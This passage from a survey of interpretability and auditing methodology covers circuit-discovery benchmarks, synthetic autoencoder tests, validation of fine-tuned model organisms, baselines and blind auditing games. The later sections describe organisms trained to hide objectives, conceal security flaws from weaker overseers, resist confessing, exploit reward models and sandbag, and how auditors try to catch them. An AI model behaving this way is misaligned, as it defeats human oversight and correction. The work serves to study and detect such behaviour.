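Precision is the share of returned edges that are right, 8/12 = 0.67. Recall is the share of true edges that the method found, 8/10 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of edges outside the circuit that the method returned, 4/190 = 2.1%. Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), or 0.73 here. Plain accuracy is misleading because so few edges belong to the circuit. This method classifies 97% of edges correctly, but one that returned nothing would classify 95% correctly.

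The false-positive rate can mislead in the same way. In a network with 20,000 edges and the same 10-edge circuit, a rate of 2.1% would mean about 421 wrong edges, and precision would drop below 2%. Researchers should therefore also report precision and the size of the network.

Most methods give every edge a score and leave the user to choose a cut-off. The AUROC, the measure Anthropic used for its sleeper-agent probes, needs no cut-off. Here it measures how well the scores separate edges in the circuit from edges outside it, and 0.5 again means chance performance.

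### Which discovery methods did well

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each edge where an intervention makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which components the network can do without, and another version does the same for edges. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an internal value changes. A refined version uses integrated gradients, which average gradients over several steps.

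ACDC beat the component version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on a few tasks had not distinguished the two. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain attribution patching did badly.

The earlier comparison relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which are an unreliable ground truth. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the hand-derived circuit for GPT-2 Small affected the output more than some inside it.

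Their own key may also be biased. The trained models had very small gradients, possibly because the team had trained them until every swap worked. The small gradients could explain why the plain gradient method and subnetwork probing did badly. If so, part of ACDC's advantage comes from how the team planted the circuits.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark was a chance to see whether such rankings hold elsewhere. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested methods on four ordinary language models and on one new model with a planted circuit for the Mary-and-John task. For ordinary models nobody knows the true circuit, so they measured faithfulness instead:

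f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the alternative, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. A circuit with f = 1 reproduces the whole network's preference. The benchmark computes f for circuits of ten sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance, lower is better) |
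|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Plain attribution patching did badly on *InterpBench*, but here it scored about as well as one of the two refined versions. This may be chance, because there was only one planted model and circuit-discovery results vary between runs.

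The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can locate where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. The researchers did not plant these variables. They proposed an algorithm and used swaps to check whether the model behaved as the algorithm predicted. A method trained with the algorithm's help did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw dimensions of the network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the benchmark improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable.

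### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the features that a network uses, and a model that performs one small task has too few features to test it. Researchers therefore skip the network and generate artificial activations from a formula. This is a parametric simulation in the statistician's sense. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use

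a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where each dᵢ is the direction of a planted feature, cᵢ is its strength in this sample (usually zero) and b is a constant. They put 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" does under "dog".

The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features it had learned. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information needed to detect the features was present. The autoencoders made mistakes even though the features were linear directions. Nonlinear features, which are often blamed for the failures of sparse autoencoders on language models, therefore can't explain the mistakes here. The test was also hard because the autoencoders had only 4,096 units, which encourages them to merge features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because autoencoders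 for language models also have too few units for the number of features.

Experiments with known features also show that reconstruction accuracy, which researchers often use to judge an autoencoder when the true features are unknown, can mislead. In *SynthSAEBench*, the type of autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best was poor at recovering features, and as the planted directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, three types explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, although a fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

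Nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so these settings are partly guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several of them and found that the same types of autoencoder still performed best.

### Newer ways to write weights

Compilers have developed in several directions since Tracr. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, groups them under "neural compilation" and includes the reverse approach, training a modified transformer that can be converted into a readable Python program. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer, which compiles a working computer into the weights of a pretrained language model. Such work might eventually let researchers place a known mechanism inside a network that has many natural ones, whereas a Tracr model contains only its program.

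Language models can now also write weights directly. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a method that needs no special language or compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading models read a game's source code, designed the computation for each unit of a small network, and wrote out the weights. One such network used only 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486. These networks could provide many new test cases, but their ground truth is less reliable than that of compiled networks because a language model can misdescribe the weights it has written. Researchers would have to check the model's design notes by intervening on the network.

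### Whether failure on a known circuit matters

A method may fail on these artificial networks and still work on natural ones, or the reverse. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has possible examples of both. Exact activation patching scored worse than chance on the planted circuit but had the best result on GPT-2 Small. Information flow routes matched a leading method on the planted circuit but did far worse on the ordinary models. The comparison is imperfect, because the benchmark uses a different measure for the planted circuit and the researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples to save time. It is still a reason not to assume that methods will rank the same way on language models as on planted circuits.

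Researchers usually reply that a method's failure on these models is informative, even if the models can't be used to rank methods. Lindner and colleagues call their models a minimum bar, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues call the same argument "worst-case analysis", but a worst-case claim requires a model at least as hard as real ones, and theirs are meant to be easier.

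This defence works when the method fails under the conditions it was designed for, but not when the failure comes from a peculiarity of the test network, such as the tiny gradients in *InterpBench*. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack. Before rejecting a method, researchers should therefore find out why it failed, for example by rerunning it on networks with the same circuit and larger gradients.

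### When several circuits fit

A deeper objection is that a network may not have one true mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly by themselves, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

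Many of these circuits probably overlap or differ only by an unnecessary connection, so the totals exaggerate the disagreement. More troubling, the team then started with two different algorithms for the function and looked for places in the network that matched each under interchange interventions. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for models that have to do many things. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but say that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

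One answer is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This may be enough for some engineering purposes, but it is harder to accept in a benchmark, where only one answer counts as correct.

Another option is to use stricter criteria, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour by itself even if the full network relies on other parts to produce it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. The strict loss in *InterpBench* enforces a similar requirement during training.

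Compiled models let researchers build two mechanisms for one behaviour. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) used Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks for the pair with a single rule, while the other checks separately that the previous letter is "a" and the current one is "b". The compiled models gave the same answers at all 98 positions in the 30 test sequences, so no black-box method could have told them apart on those inputs. An interpretability method that gives the same explanation for both is wrong about how at least one of them works.

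A method can find a working circuit that differs from the answer key, so researchers should measure faithfulness on the planted model as well as precision and recall. If a circuit has low precision but passes the same intervention tests as the planted one, they should examine it before marking it wrong.

A compiled model runs one program on every input, but a natural model may use several mechanisms for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task can share few edges and explain each other's examples poorly. A method that looks for one circuit per task could therefore score perfectly on Tracr models but average several mechanisms together in a language model.

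### Catching errors cheaply

Compiled models are most useful as a first test, much as programmers test new code on a case with a known answer. Tracr needs no training, and its circuits are generally easier to find. For most tasks, ACDC scored at least as well on the Tracr version as on the *InterpBench* version. If a method misses part of a compiled circuit, the likely cause is a mistake in its logic or code, such as a reversed sign or a layer numbered from one instead of zero. On a natural network, the same mistake would produce a plausible-looking circuit, and researchers would have no known circuit to check it against.

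The scoring procedure needs the same kind of test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) starts with 35 autoencoders trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data. It adds three that the researchers deliberately damaged, for instance by randomising their weights, and a perfect one built from the planted features. A benchmark that ranks a damaged autoencoder above the perfect one is measuring the wrong thing.

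## Checking the finished model

A compiled model's weights are determined by its program, but a fine-tuned model organism contains whatever its training produced, so researchers need to measure the finished model before they run any auditing tool on it. White, Pham and colleagues (2023) give similar advice about simulated data in *How to check a simulation study*. They recommend generating one very large dataset and fitting the formula that produced it, which should recover the values the researcher chose. They once traced a puzzling result to code that drew one set of random effects at the start and reused it in every repetition, so the data varied less than they had intended.

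Builders of model organisms rarely check much beyond the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared 11 earlier projects. All 11 reported how often the behaviour appeared, but only four clearly reported the model's general knowledge, and none fully measured the quality of its ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues propose checking all three, and also whether the model's reasoning or activations reveal the behaviour.

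### Whether the behaviour appears only when it should

Researchers first measure the expression rate r on prompts that contain the trigger. They then remove the trigger, keep the rest of each prompt the same, and measure the rate again. This second rate, r_c, should be close to the original model's rate.

Wang and colleagues used both rates to check a new set of models with demographic biases in medical reasoning. Some tend to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, some recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and some choose low doses for Asian patients. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B only on which multiple-choice answer to pick, so that the training would not supply any reasoning the model wrote out.

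A good r_c is above zero here, because the biased answer is sometimes correct. The original model chose the most aggressive treatment in 29.6% of questions about young patients and 22.8% of matched questions about other patients. The team therefore accepted an age-biased model if r was at least 60% and r_c at most 30%, and used the same limits for race. The original model chose arthritis less than 5% of the time, so the team set stricter limits for that bias, requiring r of at least 75% and r_c of at most 5%. Of 603 candidates, 163 passed.

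These limits are less exact than they look because each rate comes from only 50 questions. If a model answers each question once, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a model with a true rate of 55% could easily pass. Models that pass by luck also have inflated measured rates, so researchers should measure every model that passes again on fresh prompts.

### Whether the rest of the model is intact

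Wang and colleagues test general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 open-ended questions. A model built for a particular field also needs a test in that field, such as the 100 ordinary medical questions they gave the clinical models. They don't test instruction-following separately, but the IFEval benchmark does, using a program to check whether the model followed each instruction.

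Damage to a model's ability to converse puts black-box methods at an unfair disadvantage, even if the planted behaviour has nothing to do with conversation. When asked to explain a decision, one of the released *Pando* models, which had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no explanation.

### Whether the reasoning or activations give it away

To test whether each organism still reasoned like its original model, the team had both solve the same school maths problems. A language model judge saw some labelled solutions from each, then guessed which model had written each of 100 new ones. If the two models reason alike, the judge should be right about half the time.

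The activation check uses Minder and colleagues' method for identifying the topic of fine-tuning from activation differences, and counts how many of the resulting words relate to the planted behaviour.

The team converts each result to a score on which 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from its original model:

knowledge = min(A/A₀, 1)

conversation = min(S/S₀, 1)

reasoning = min(2(1 − d), 1)

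activations = 1 − a

Here A and S are the organism's MMLU and MT-Bench scores, and A₀ and S₀ are the original model's. d is the judge's accuracy, and a is the share of relevant words.

They applied these measures to 80 of the car-buying *Pando* models and to a new version of each, trained with preference optimisation. The table shows averages for the simplest rules, which have one level of questions, and the most complex, which have four.

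| | Original model | Released, one level | Released, four levels | Retrained, one level | Retrained, four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 57.6% | 56.2% | 54.6% | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Judge's accuracy | 50% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| Relevant words in activations | 0% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Across all 80 released models, conversation was at 85.7% of the original model's level and reasoning was at 46.7%. The reasoning figure means that the judge identified the source of a solution about 77% of the time, not that the reasoning was half as good. The knowledge test alone would have missed most of this damage.

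On all these scores, the original model is the ideal. This is reasonable for finding accidental damage, but a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might also reason differently from its predecessor. The original model scores 1 on everything, so the scores are useful only alongside evidence that the planted behaviour is present.

### Whether the scores predict what tools find

If damage to an organism affects how well tools work on it, a benchmark built from damaged organisms could rank the tools wrongly. Wang and colleagues tested for this effect by running nine methods on both versions of the 80 *Pando* models. Both versions of a model follow the same rule, so comparing them cancels out the rule's difficulty. Changes in the four scores explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what the number of levels explained. They also explained 16% for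 a circuit-tracing method, but leaving out a single model could make that result disappear. No correlation for the other seven methods remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

One pair of models suggests how the effect might arise. The rule depended mostly on the car's brand, and the model usually rejected BMWs. Across six rejected BMWs and all the layers read, brand names appeared in the logit lens's top ten words 13 times in the released model and 64 times in the retrained one. An agent reading these words inferred a rule based only on price in four of five attempts with the released model, and a rule that included the brand in four of five attempts with the retrained model.

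Simply comparing the 80 released models with one another would have been misleading, because their rules differ in difficulty. Nearly every method did better on the more capable models, but this was equally true of an agent that saw only ten of the model's decisions and never interacted with it, so the model's general abilities could not have helped. Some rules have several levels but in practice depend on a single fact about the car, and these are easier to discover and damage the model less when trained in. After the team controlled for this, no significant correlations remained.

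They also checked 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained in different ways. The logit lens found more in models with higher scores for knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), conversation (0.61) and reasoning (0.58). Results from activation oracles had no significant relationship with any of these scores. Preference-trained models scored higher than the others on these abilities, and the logit lens also found more in them, so the training recipe may account for most of the correlation.

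The clinical models gave the least consistent results. For all 163, the team measured how many of the words produced by the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, were relevant to the planted bias. Models that conversed better tended to produce more relevant words for the race bias (a correlation of 0.29) but fewer for the gender bias (−0.40) and the age bias (−0.49), and nobody has explained why the direction differs.

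The team also had a language model audit each clinical model and scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The evidence is thin for their conclusion that the validation scores predict auditing success. Only one of the 60 correlations they calculated between a validation score and the auditor's score remained significant after correction. How often the clinical model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.79. Models with the race bias mentioned it in 79% of their biased answers, compared with 9% for models with the age bias.

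The validation scores are good at revealing damage to a model organism, but researchers can't use them to correct a tool's results on a damaged one, since they wouldn't know which way to adjust the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the criteria are only proxies for realism, so a developer could optimise the scores without making the model more realistic.

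### Training that does less damage

In the clinical models, preference optimisation preserved medical ability better than supervised fine-tuning. Age-biased models that passed kept 87.5% of the original model's accuracy on ordinary medical questions after preference optimisation, compared with 74.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation penalises drifting from the original model, but the penalty alone does not explain the advantage. When Wang and colleagues added a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning, medical accuracy barely changed.

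Preference optimisation also needed an extra loss term that directly rewarded the preferred answer to install the behaviour. The standard loss rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely. Without the extra term, the average expression rate of the age bias fell from 62.7% to 17.3%, and many models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words.

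**Mixing in chat data.** Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in unrelated data to weaken traces in the activations. In the clinical models, adding an equal amount of general chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, lowering the score by 0.028 to 0.157. The models were copying the style of the added data. One chat dataset was heavily formatted, and models trained with it put bullet points in 11.1% of their maths solutions, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Another dataset was terse, and training with it roughly halved the number of lines. Training on chat data alone lowered the score by a similar amount, so the medical data did not cause the drop.

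The activations of the clinical models had almost no traces to remove, so Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. Preserving medical accuracy can be such a reason. In gender-biased models trained by supervised fine-tuning, chat data raised medical accuracy from 79.1% to 95.7% of the original level. A team that needs a competent medical model may reasonably add chat data, even if the model then uses some bullet points.

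**Merging.** The team's preferred remedy is to take a weighted average of the original weights W₀ and the fine-tuned weights W₁:

W(q) = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁ = W₀ + q(W₁ − W₀).

The second form shows that merging scales down everything the fine-tuning changed. The model is the full organism at q = 1 and the original model at q = 0.

Merging is useful if it reduces the damage faster than it weakens the behaviour. The team tested one age-biased model at decreasing values of q. Its expression rate was 72% at q = 1 and stayed between 72% and 76% down to q = 0.8, while the rate without the trigger did not change. At q = 0.6 and below, the expression rate was under the 60% limit. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original level, and the reasoning score rose from 0.91 to 1. A q of about 0.8 therefore removes some of the damage without measurably weakening the behaviour.

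The average benefit was small. Merging raised preference-trained models' combined score for all the criteria from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. The race and gender gains are within the margin of error, as there was little damage left to repair. Merging requires no further training, so it is worth trying, but researchers need to repeat the behaviour checks at the chosen q.

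### Are existing organisms "fried"?

Arcadia Alignment used a different set of tests on three families of organisms: models trained to play characters, *AuditBench* models built on Qwen, and models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data. They measured general knowledge, instruction-following, excessive refusals and the ability to predict ordinary web text. They also scored preference coherence from 0 to 1 by asking each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking how well a consistent set of preferences explained the choices.

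Almost every model organism had much less coherent preferences than its original model. Most did well on general knowledge, but none came close to its original model on the full set of tests. One *AuditBench* model, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. It sometimes began its reasoning with stray words in other languages and sometimes skipped the section.

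The team also read ordinary responses and noticed that fiction from the training data had leaked into 15.2% of completions, a problem no standard benchmark would have caught. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, a model trained to flatter said it was the communication patterns of PRISM-4.

An *AuditBench* author replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, because it is harder to make a model keep a secret when it writes out its reasoning. They had used a new chat format with no reasoning section, which probably explains the broken reasoning. They hardly used the Qwen models afterwards, and all their main results came from Llama. This answers the complaint about reasoning well, but it doesn't explain why the models kept mentioning PRISM-4.

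Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak. Poor prediction of web text is not clearly a fault in a model trained to be an assistant. The losses in general knowledge were small, except in models trained to be poetic, flattering or humorous, which might not be expected to answer exam questions well. For similar reasons, some models would be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and one trained to be very good may refuse more often. The commenter concluded that the models were not broken, though the loss of preference coherence might be real, and that the planted traits were too obvious for a hard auditing test.

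A low score does not always mean that training damaged the model. For example, a model trained to speak in verse should fail a test that asks for plain prose. Researchers should therefore write down beforehand which changes the planted behaviour is expected to cause, and treat only the others as side effects.

### Models that contradict themselves

The preference test also has a weakness, because it makes a model choose even when it has no preference. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which such comparisons included a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. Answers that look incoherent may instead reflect indifference or different readings of an ambiguous question.

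They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions where neither excuse is likely, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and a language model sorted the answers into groups that one person could not sincerely hold together. The score for a question is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. A model that always takes the same position scores 0, and one that splits evenly between two incompatible positions scores 0.69.

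The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 0.06. The fine-tuned organisms, all based on GPT-4.1, scored between 0.10 and 0.85 higher. A model trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. Another organism, which other researchers had described as adopting a Hitler persona, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they were as when they asked who it was. The training had apparently made the model bring up Hitler in general rather than giving it a stable persona.

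The sorting was reliable. It was exactly right on 87 sets of artificial answers with known groups, and a much smaller language model usually gave the same result. The choice of questions is a greater concern, since many cover topics on which companies specifically train their models to answer consistently. Two of the least coherent organisms had lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a maths test, so they may have been generally damaged. But others gave contradictory answers without losing any points on the maths test.

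Mixing in harmless data restored normal coherence in two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, but Graham and colleagues tried it on only a few models, and not on the most incoherent ones. The same data can stabilise a model's opinions while changing how it formats a maths solution, so this result is consistent with the finding that chat data makes reasoning less natural. For claims about a model's goals or persona, coherence is probably the more important of the two checks, because a model whose supposed goal changes from one answer to the next may have no goal to study.

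### Models that are meant to hide something

An organism that withholds knowledge needs further checks, because it can look like one that never had the knowledge. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied models that look for security flaws in code and conceal those that a weaker overseer would miss. They use three measures:

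- **Selectivity** is the share of easy flaws the model reports when simply asked, minus the share of hard ones.
- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average share of hard flaws that researchers recover when they try various ways of making the model talk.
- **Retention** is the share of hard cases in which the model's private reasoning names the flaw.

Each measure catches a different failure. Their version of a password-locked model was highly selective, but two steps of training on a weaker model's answers recovered 61% of the hard flaws. An auditing method's success on such a model may only show that the model was weak. Low retention can instead make a good method fail, because no method can recover knowledge that training has destroyed. But the retention measure depends on visible reasoning, so it would miss knowledge that a model uses without writing it down.

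Robustness can also conflict with the earlier checks. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their organisms not to confess because a model that readily admits its behaviour is an unrealistic test. But each extra round of training could damage the model.

### When a check fails

Researchers can discard a model that fails the check, retrain it, or keep it and report its results separately. Statisticians face the same choice when a simulation produces unusable data or a method returns no answer, and they often don't say what they did. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies. Only 23% of the studies mentioned such failures, and only 14% explained how they had handled them.

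The omission can matter for decades. A 1996 simulation paper, cited more than 8,000 times, supported the rule that a common type of medical analysis needs ten events, such as deaths, for each variable. Later researchers found that its results depended on how it had treated runs in which the analysis failed.

Discarding a failed organism removes it for every tool, so the comparison between tools remains fair. Pawel and colleagues similarly note that unusable datasets rarely bias the results. But discarding organisms changes which models the results describe. When Wang and colleagues retrained the *Pando* models, their default settings worked for all 20 of the simplest rules but only 7 of the 20 most complex. If they had discarded the failures, the remaining models would have had mostly simple rules, which are easier for every tool.

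**Retraining** keeps the difficult cases. The team retrained the 17 failed models with different settings until each followed its rule at least 95% of the time. But the complex rules then tended to get more aggressive training, so any extra damage in those models could come from the rule or the settings. Retraining also needs a limit, or researchers may continue until they get a model that suits them.

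It is best to report results separately for models that have the planted behaviour but fail another check. Researchers can still score tools on a model that converses poorly or has an obvious trace in its activations, because they know which behaviour was planted. If a tool succeeds only on the models with traces, a single average would hide this.

Researchers should choose between these options before they see any tool's results. Otherwise, they could justify dropping whichever models produced inconvenient results. They should also report the number of failures for each recipe, even if it is zero. White and colleagues treat this number as a result in itself, and it is useful to know when a recipe works one time in four.

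For an auditing study, the rule might allow three training attempts per organism, with settings listed in advance. If the behaviour is still too weak, or appears without its trigger, the team discards the organism and reports it as a failure. If the behaviour is present but conversational ability is below 90% of the original level, or more than 5% of the words read from the activations are relevant, the team keeps the organism and reports the tools' results on it separately. These numbers are arbitrary, so the team should also publish each organism's scores to let readers apply different limits.

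## Choosing baselines, controls and blinding

Even on models that have passed their checks, a tool's score means little until researchers know what a simpler method would have scored. In one group of *Pando* models, an agent that used the logit lens correctly predicted 74.6% of the models' decisions. The same agent predicted 75.0% without the logit lens, so the tool did not improve its predictions.

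### The elicitation confounder

A white-box tool can seem to reveal a hidden rule when simply asking the model would have revealed it too. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they designed *Pando* to control for it. Its 720 models each follow a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to violate a safety policy, and form three groups of 240 that differ in how they explain themselves:

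- **No explanations.** The training data contained only inputs and decisions.
- **True explanations.** Each decision came with a reason that named the fields the rule uses.
- **False explanations.** The reason came from a decoy rule that shares no fields with the real one. A model that decides by whether logging is off might cite the user's access to tools.

The agent sees ten random inputs with the model's decisions, and may also see one tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 uses this material to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The score is the share it predicts correctly. One of the tools, which is black-box, prefills the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then records how the model continues.

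| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

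The only white-box tools that helped consistently were the gradient method and relevance patching, which refines it. With true explanations, relevance patching beat the agent without tools by 6.4 points, while asking the model for its reasons gained 8.8 points. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. Researchers who made only the first comparison would have credited the 6.4-point gain to looking inside the model.

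Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y once D, V and X are known. If the explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on the explanation.

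The limit applies only to a perfect predictor. A real agent may use the ten decisions badly, and a tool can then help by drawing attention to information the agent already had. *Pando* provides some evidence of this. A simple program with no access to the model's internals searched for decision trees that fit the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, beating the agent without tools in each. With false explanations, it roughly matched relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage because it was built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, but its success suggests that part of the white-box gain could have come from better use of the same ten decisions.

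The white-box tools look better on the other task, identifying which fields the rule uses. In models without explanations, relevance patching had an F1 of 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for the agent alone. To see why other tools did worse, the team examined how much importance each tool gave the fields in 80 car-buying models. Whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond the effects of the field's identity and value. For the logit lens, it explained 2%, while the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed which fields the model was processing, whether or not they affected the decision.

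The gap between a tool and its baseline also depends on the task's difficulty and how much data the baseline gets. With rules that used four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%. The more common answer makes up 50–60% of decisions by design, so a program that always gave it would score almost as well. When the agent saw only three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching's lead over the agent alone grew to about 10 points in the groups without true explanations. Researchers should include a trivial baseline and test more than one data budget.

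### Giving every method the same chance

A comparison also favours whichever method the researchers spent the most time improving, even if they meant to be fair. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 *AuditBench* models to tune the strength of their steering vectors and the filters on other white-box tools. Their main results include models from this set, including the document-trained model with a bias against AI regulation, on which the sparse autoencoder did well.

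All 12 models used for tuning had the weaker training against disclosure, and six of them were also document-trained. White-box tools raised the average success rate only among models with both kinds of training. Six of the 14 models in that group were used for tuning, so some of the gain may come from the tuning. Reporting results for the other eight separately would show how much.

Baselines need tuning too. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve an agent that used white-box tools. The best version predicted decisions 1 to 2 points better than relevance patching. To credit that improvement to white-box access, researchers would need to run a similar search for a better black-box agent. They should at least report how many versions of each method they tried and on which models.

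**Access to a reference model.** Many white-box tools compare a model organism with the model it was trained from. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles and the logit lens with and without this comparison. Both tools scored higher with the comparison wherever their scores were high enough to distinguish from noise. The comparison also changed the conclusions about training recipes. For a trained preference for Italian food, oracles found large differences between recipes when they had access to the original model and almost none without it.

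An outside auditor may have no earlier version of a company's model to compare it with. The company has one, but if the fault arose in training before that version, both models will have it and the comparison may miss it. Researchers should therefore say which reference model each tool used and, where the tool allows it, also report results without a reference model.

### Blinding the investigators

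An investigator who knows the planted behaviour can find hints of it in almost any output. To guard against this, Marks and colleagues (2025) had one group train a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them identified the objective.

This is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective without knowing it in advance, but weak evidence about which tools they need, because teams differ in skill and nobody can play again after learning the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which they could restart from the same position as often as they liked. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers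 ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing. The researchers warn that the 42% may be too high for a new model, because they had also used the game to develop the agent. The agents sometimes failed in ways people would not, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help a human team as much.

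Language models are also not automatically blind. If a benchmark's list of behaviours is public, a newer investigator may have seen it in training.

Blind and unblinded scores measure different things. For oracles and steering, Szablewski and colleagues had one language model guess the planted behaviour from the tool's output. A second model, which had been told the behaviour, graded the guess. This two-step method measures whether someone who doesn't know the behaviour could recognise the evidence for it. For the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a judge that had been told the behaviour picked out relevant words directly. A high score from this method shows that the evidence is present, but not that someone could recognise it without knowing the behaviour.

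Blinding also has to last until the investigators commit to an answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team developed most of its methods before receiving the models, worked to a time limit, and did not learn its first-round results before the second round. After the game, the researchers tried more methods knowing the answers. Some looked promising, but the researchers say this is not strong evidence that the team could have won with them.

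### Models with nothing to find

Three of Taylor and colleagues' five models were benign. Some models also had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, which the builders could add to provoke false alarms. In the first round, the investigators caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three benign ones. Without the benign models, the investigators would have scored one out of two, and a team that accused every model would have scored two out of two.

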